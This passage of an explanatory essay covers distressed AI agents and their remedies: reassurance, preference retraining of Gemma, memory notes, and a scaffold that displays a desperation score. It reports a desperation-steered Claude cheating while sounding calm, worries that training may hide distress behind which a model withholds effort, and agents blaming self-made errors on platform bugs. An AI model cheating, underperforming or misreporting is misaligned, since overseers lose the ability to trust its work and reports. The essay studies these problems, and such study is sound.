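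These nudges changed the agents' recent context. Opus 4.1 could see the loop and was not in one. Its message gave Gemini something new to respond to. The effect was short-lived for Grok, which fell into the same pattern dozens more times that week.

The summary presents Gemini's silence as the greatest success. Gemini went more than 100 minutes without posting on the fourth day and more than 175 on the fifth, although it sometimes went back to announcing that it was waiting silently. Posting less would have kept repetitive messages out of its context. But silence is poor evidence of calm, because a judge has no text to score. The following week, according to AI Digest's timeline, the agents were again constantly fighting "platform bugs" that were mostly their own mistakes.

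A rule works better if the agent can't skip it. AI Digest reports that on the day in May 2026 when the agents reviewed their memories, GPT-5.5 wrote a script to prevent duplicates, which blocked a chat message until the sender had filled in four fields. A similar script could make an agent check its last screenshot before recording a fault in its notes, but none of the agents seems to have built one.

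### Calming the model

Reassurance is the simplest remedy for a model that becomes distressed easily. In *Gemma Needs Help*, the researchers told Gemma before each puzzle that it was "naturally calm and centered", and ended every rejection by cheerfully telling it that a solution and a proof of impossibility "are wins". In three-turn conversations, the mean frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2. But 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more, a higher share than for any model outside Google's two families without reassurance.

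The soothing words may not fully explain the improvement. The puzzle was falsely presented as solvable, and the added line gave Gemma permission to conclude that it had no solution, which changed the task as well as the tone. An agent's operator could likewise make "this can't be done" an acceptable report.

Retraining worked far better. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two replies to the same question and adjusts its weights to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. They collected calm replies that Gemma had written with the reassurance in place, all from conversations that scored 0 or 1 throughout. They then removed the reassurance and paired each calm reply with one that had scored 3 or more. This in effect trained Gemma to give the same kind of calm reply without the reassurance.

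Training Gemma on 280 pairs reduced the average share of responses scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles and conversations of up to three turns, yet the improvement extended to factual questions, hostile users and eight-turn conversations. Gemma's scores on mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall.

Most of the training examples were mild. Of the 280 rejected replies, 185 scored exactly 3 and only 33 scored 5 or more. Discouraging mild frustration was apparently enough to prevent most breakdowns, which fits the idea that early complaints make stronger ones more likely.

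Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies, with no frustrated replies for contrast, did not reduce its frustration. A version trained on the replies of a cheerful "teacher" became slightly more frustrated. Its replies were also longer, averaging 704 words on the factual and opinion questions, compared with 321 for the original. The researchers think this partly explains the result, because longer replies leave more room for emotional remarks.

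### A calm model with bad notes

The retrained Gemma did much worse when the text it had to continue already expressed distress. No model consistently recovered from the cut-off outbursts, and 38% of the retrained Gemma's continuations of them scored 5 or higher. This was better than the original Gemma's result, but only about as good as the base model's.

In the toy model's terms, training greatly reduced c, the tone with blank notes, but left g substantial once very distressed text was in view. Suppose an operator replaces a gloomy agent's model with a calmer one and keeps the notes. The new model might have stayed calm with blank notes, but it would be reading a year of despairing notes written by the old one. Replacing the model would then fix only part of the problem, so the operator would have good reason to clean up the notes too.

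The 38% is probably too high an estimate for notes, because an unfinished outburst is a much stronger cue than a note. A direct test would give the retrained Gemma a bitter memory and an ordinary task, but nobody appears to have run one.

Developers might also train models to recover from distress. The 280 pairs compared complete replies, so they never trained Gemma to calm down after a bad start. New pairs could begin with a distressed passage or memory and reward the continuation that returns to the task.

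### Does training only hide the distress?

Training a model not to sound upset might leave the underlying state in place. The model could then still cut corners or withhold effort, and its operator would no longer have its tone as a warning. This is a realistic worry. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation, it sometimes cheated while its writing stayed calm.

*Gemma Needs Help* looked for hidden distress in two ways. One was to repeat the training while allowing only some of the model's layers to change. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last ones influence wording most directly. Changing only the layers from 40 onwards barely helped, but changing only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as changing them all. If the training had only taught Gemma to avoid certain words, changing the late layers should have been enough.

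They also estimated which words the model's middle layers favoured. They sorted about 1,200 emotion words into six groups, such as anger and sadness, and compared the strength of each group with its usual level in ordinary chats. Then they had both versions of Gemma read the same distressed conversation. In the original, anger averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn, and sadness later replaced it. In the retrained version, no negative emotion rose more than 0.2 standard deviations above normal.

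Both versions read identical text, so the difference must come from the training. But the measure depends on emotion words, which the training discouraged. A model could have become less inclined towards words like "furious" throughout its layers while keeping whatever makes it cut corners. The researchers acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect because a measurement can be checked only against the tone of the text.

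Behaviour is a better check for hidden distress. The retrained versions of Gemma that Jhaveri and colleagues tested broke fewer rules as well as sounding calmer, which is some evidence against it. *Gemma Needs Help* is less confident about more capable models, which may be better at controlling what they reveal. It favours preventing the instability earlier in training, and warns against training a model's written reasoning to sound calm, because that reasoning is useful for monitoring.

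### Changing the notes

Remedies for the notes have much less evidence behind them. Lee and colleagues found that linking each lesson to the record it came from reduced the failures that memory caused, but they measured task success, not mood. They instructed their agents to open the record whenever a lesson lacked detail, conflicted with another lesson or came from a failed run. In the simulated worlds, the agents opened a record in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. A complaint usually comes from a failure, so the instruction would cover it, but an agent that is certain its platform is hostile might still see no reason to open the record.

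It also appears that no one has tested whether rewriting an agent's notes in neutral language affects its mood. The June intervention comes closest, because it left a correction in Gemini's memory. But Gemini wrote that correction itself, after an afternoon in which its companions, the evidence it had and its success at installing Hyphanet had also changed.

Shortening the notes might also break the cycle. On the memory day in May, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its memory by 95%, to 823 words, and, like many of the other agents, moved most of its notes to files outside the prompt. A complaint in such a file would affect the agent only when it opened the file. But the agents made these changes to remember better, and nobody measured whether they became calmer.

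### Showing an agent its own desperation score

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a scaffold that adds a one-line mood reading to the agent's prompt. The line starts with a figure such as "desperation 34%", followed by figures for calm, confidence, frustration and overall pressure. After each finished reply, a program recalculates the reading from records of events, such as failed tool calls, repeated attempts and replies that the safety checks rejected, and stores it. The program ignores the agent's tone, so a complaint alone can't worsen the reading.

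Overall pressure combines the other four figures:

pressure = 0.45 × desperation + 0.25 × frustration + 0.15 × (100 − confidence) + 0.15 × (100 − calm)

Desperation has the largest weight because Anthropic found that it can drive cheating. Brady can't observe the model's internal state and says that inferring it from failed actions is an extrapolation.

In April 2026 a bug made the safety check reject everything the agent wrote, even one-word acknowledgements. Desperation rose from 0 to 80% within two cycles, while calm stayed at 83% because the program changes that figure slowly. The agent correctly identified the check as the cause in its log, and the operator fixed the bug. Brady credits the reading only with making the problem visible. The agent might have reached the same diagnosis without the reading.

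Seeing "desperation 80%" might make an agent more desperate, since the mood statements in Subaharan's experiment enlarged the swings in tone. Springdrift's score would then rise only if the agent failed more often, perhaps by rushing or retrying. The score could also fall if the reading led the agent to pause.

As an invented example, suppose an agent would fail four times per session without the display, and each failure adds 10 points to the score. If every 10 points shown cause another 0.2 failures in the next session, failures settle at 4/(1 − 0.2), or 5 per session. If every 10 points prevent 0.2 failures, they settle at 4/(1 + 0.2), or about 3.3. The same display can therefore raise or lower the number of failures, depending on how the agent reacts.

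The calm figure could also prolong the effect of past trouble. Each cycle, it moves only 15% of the way to its new target, so after a bad spell it takes more than four good cycles to recover half the drop. Meanwhile, the agent reads that it is less calm than usual, even though nothing is currently wrong.

Springdrift offers the agent seven responses to a high reading, including pausing, reducing the task and doing nothing. Brady recommends that the agent write down what it knows, calling this the most consistently useful response and claiming that it "has no failure mode", but the Village's records suggest that it does. An agent that writes down a false diagnosis under pressure may still be reading it months later, and Springdrift encourages the agent to store lessons permanently. Springdrift is more cautious with its safety checks, which a high reading can never loosen. Brady removed an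 earlier link between the readings and the checks because an agent under pressure needs stricter checks.

The display also misses pressure on an agent whose actions succeed, as Brady acknowledges. The score stays low in that case, so a model that cheated to pass a test could look calm.

Brady's evidence comes from one agent with one operator, and there was no comparison run with the display off. A proper test would start four copies of the agent from the same saved point with different displays. The first would see no reading, the second a count of failures, the third the usual scores, and the fourth a desperation score set falsely high. If the fourth copy retried more or wrote bleaker notes than the third, the score itself would be contributing to the loop. Comparing the second and third would show whether the emotional labels have any effect beyond that of the failure count.
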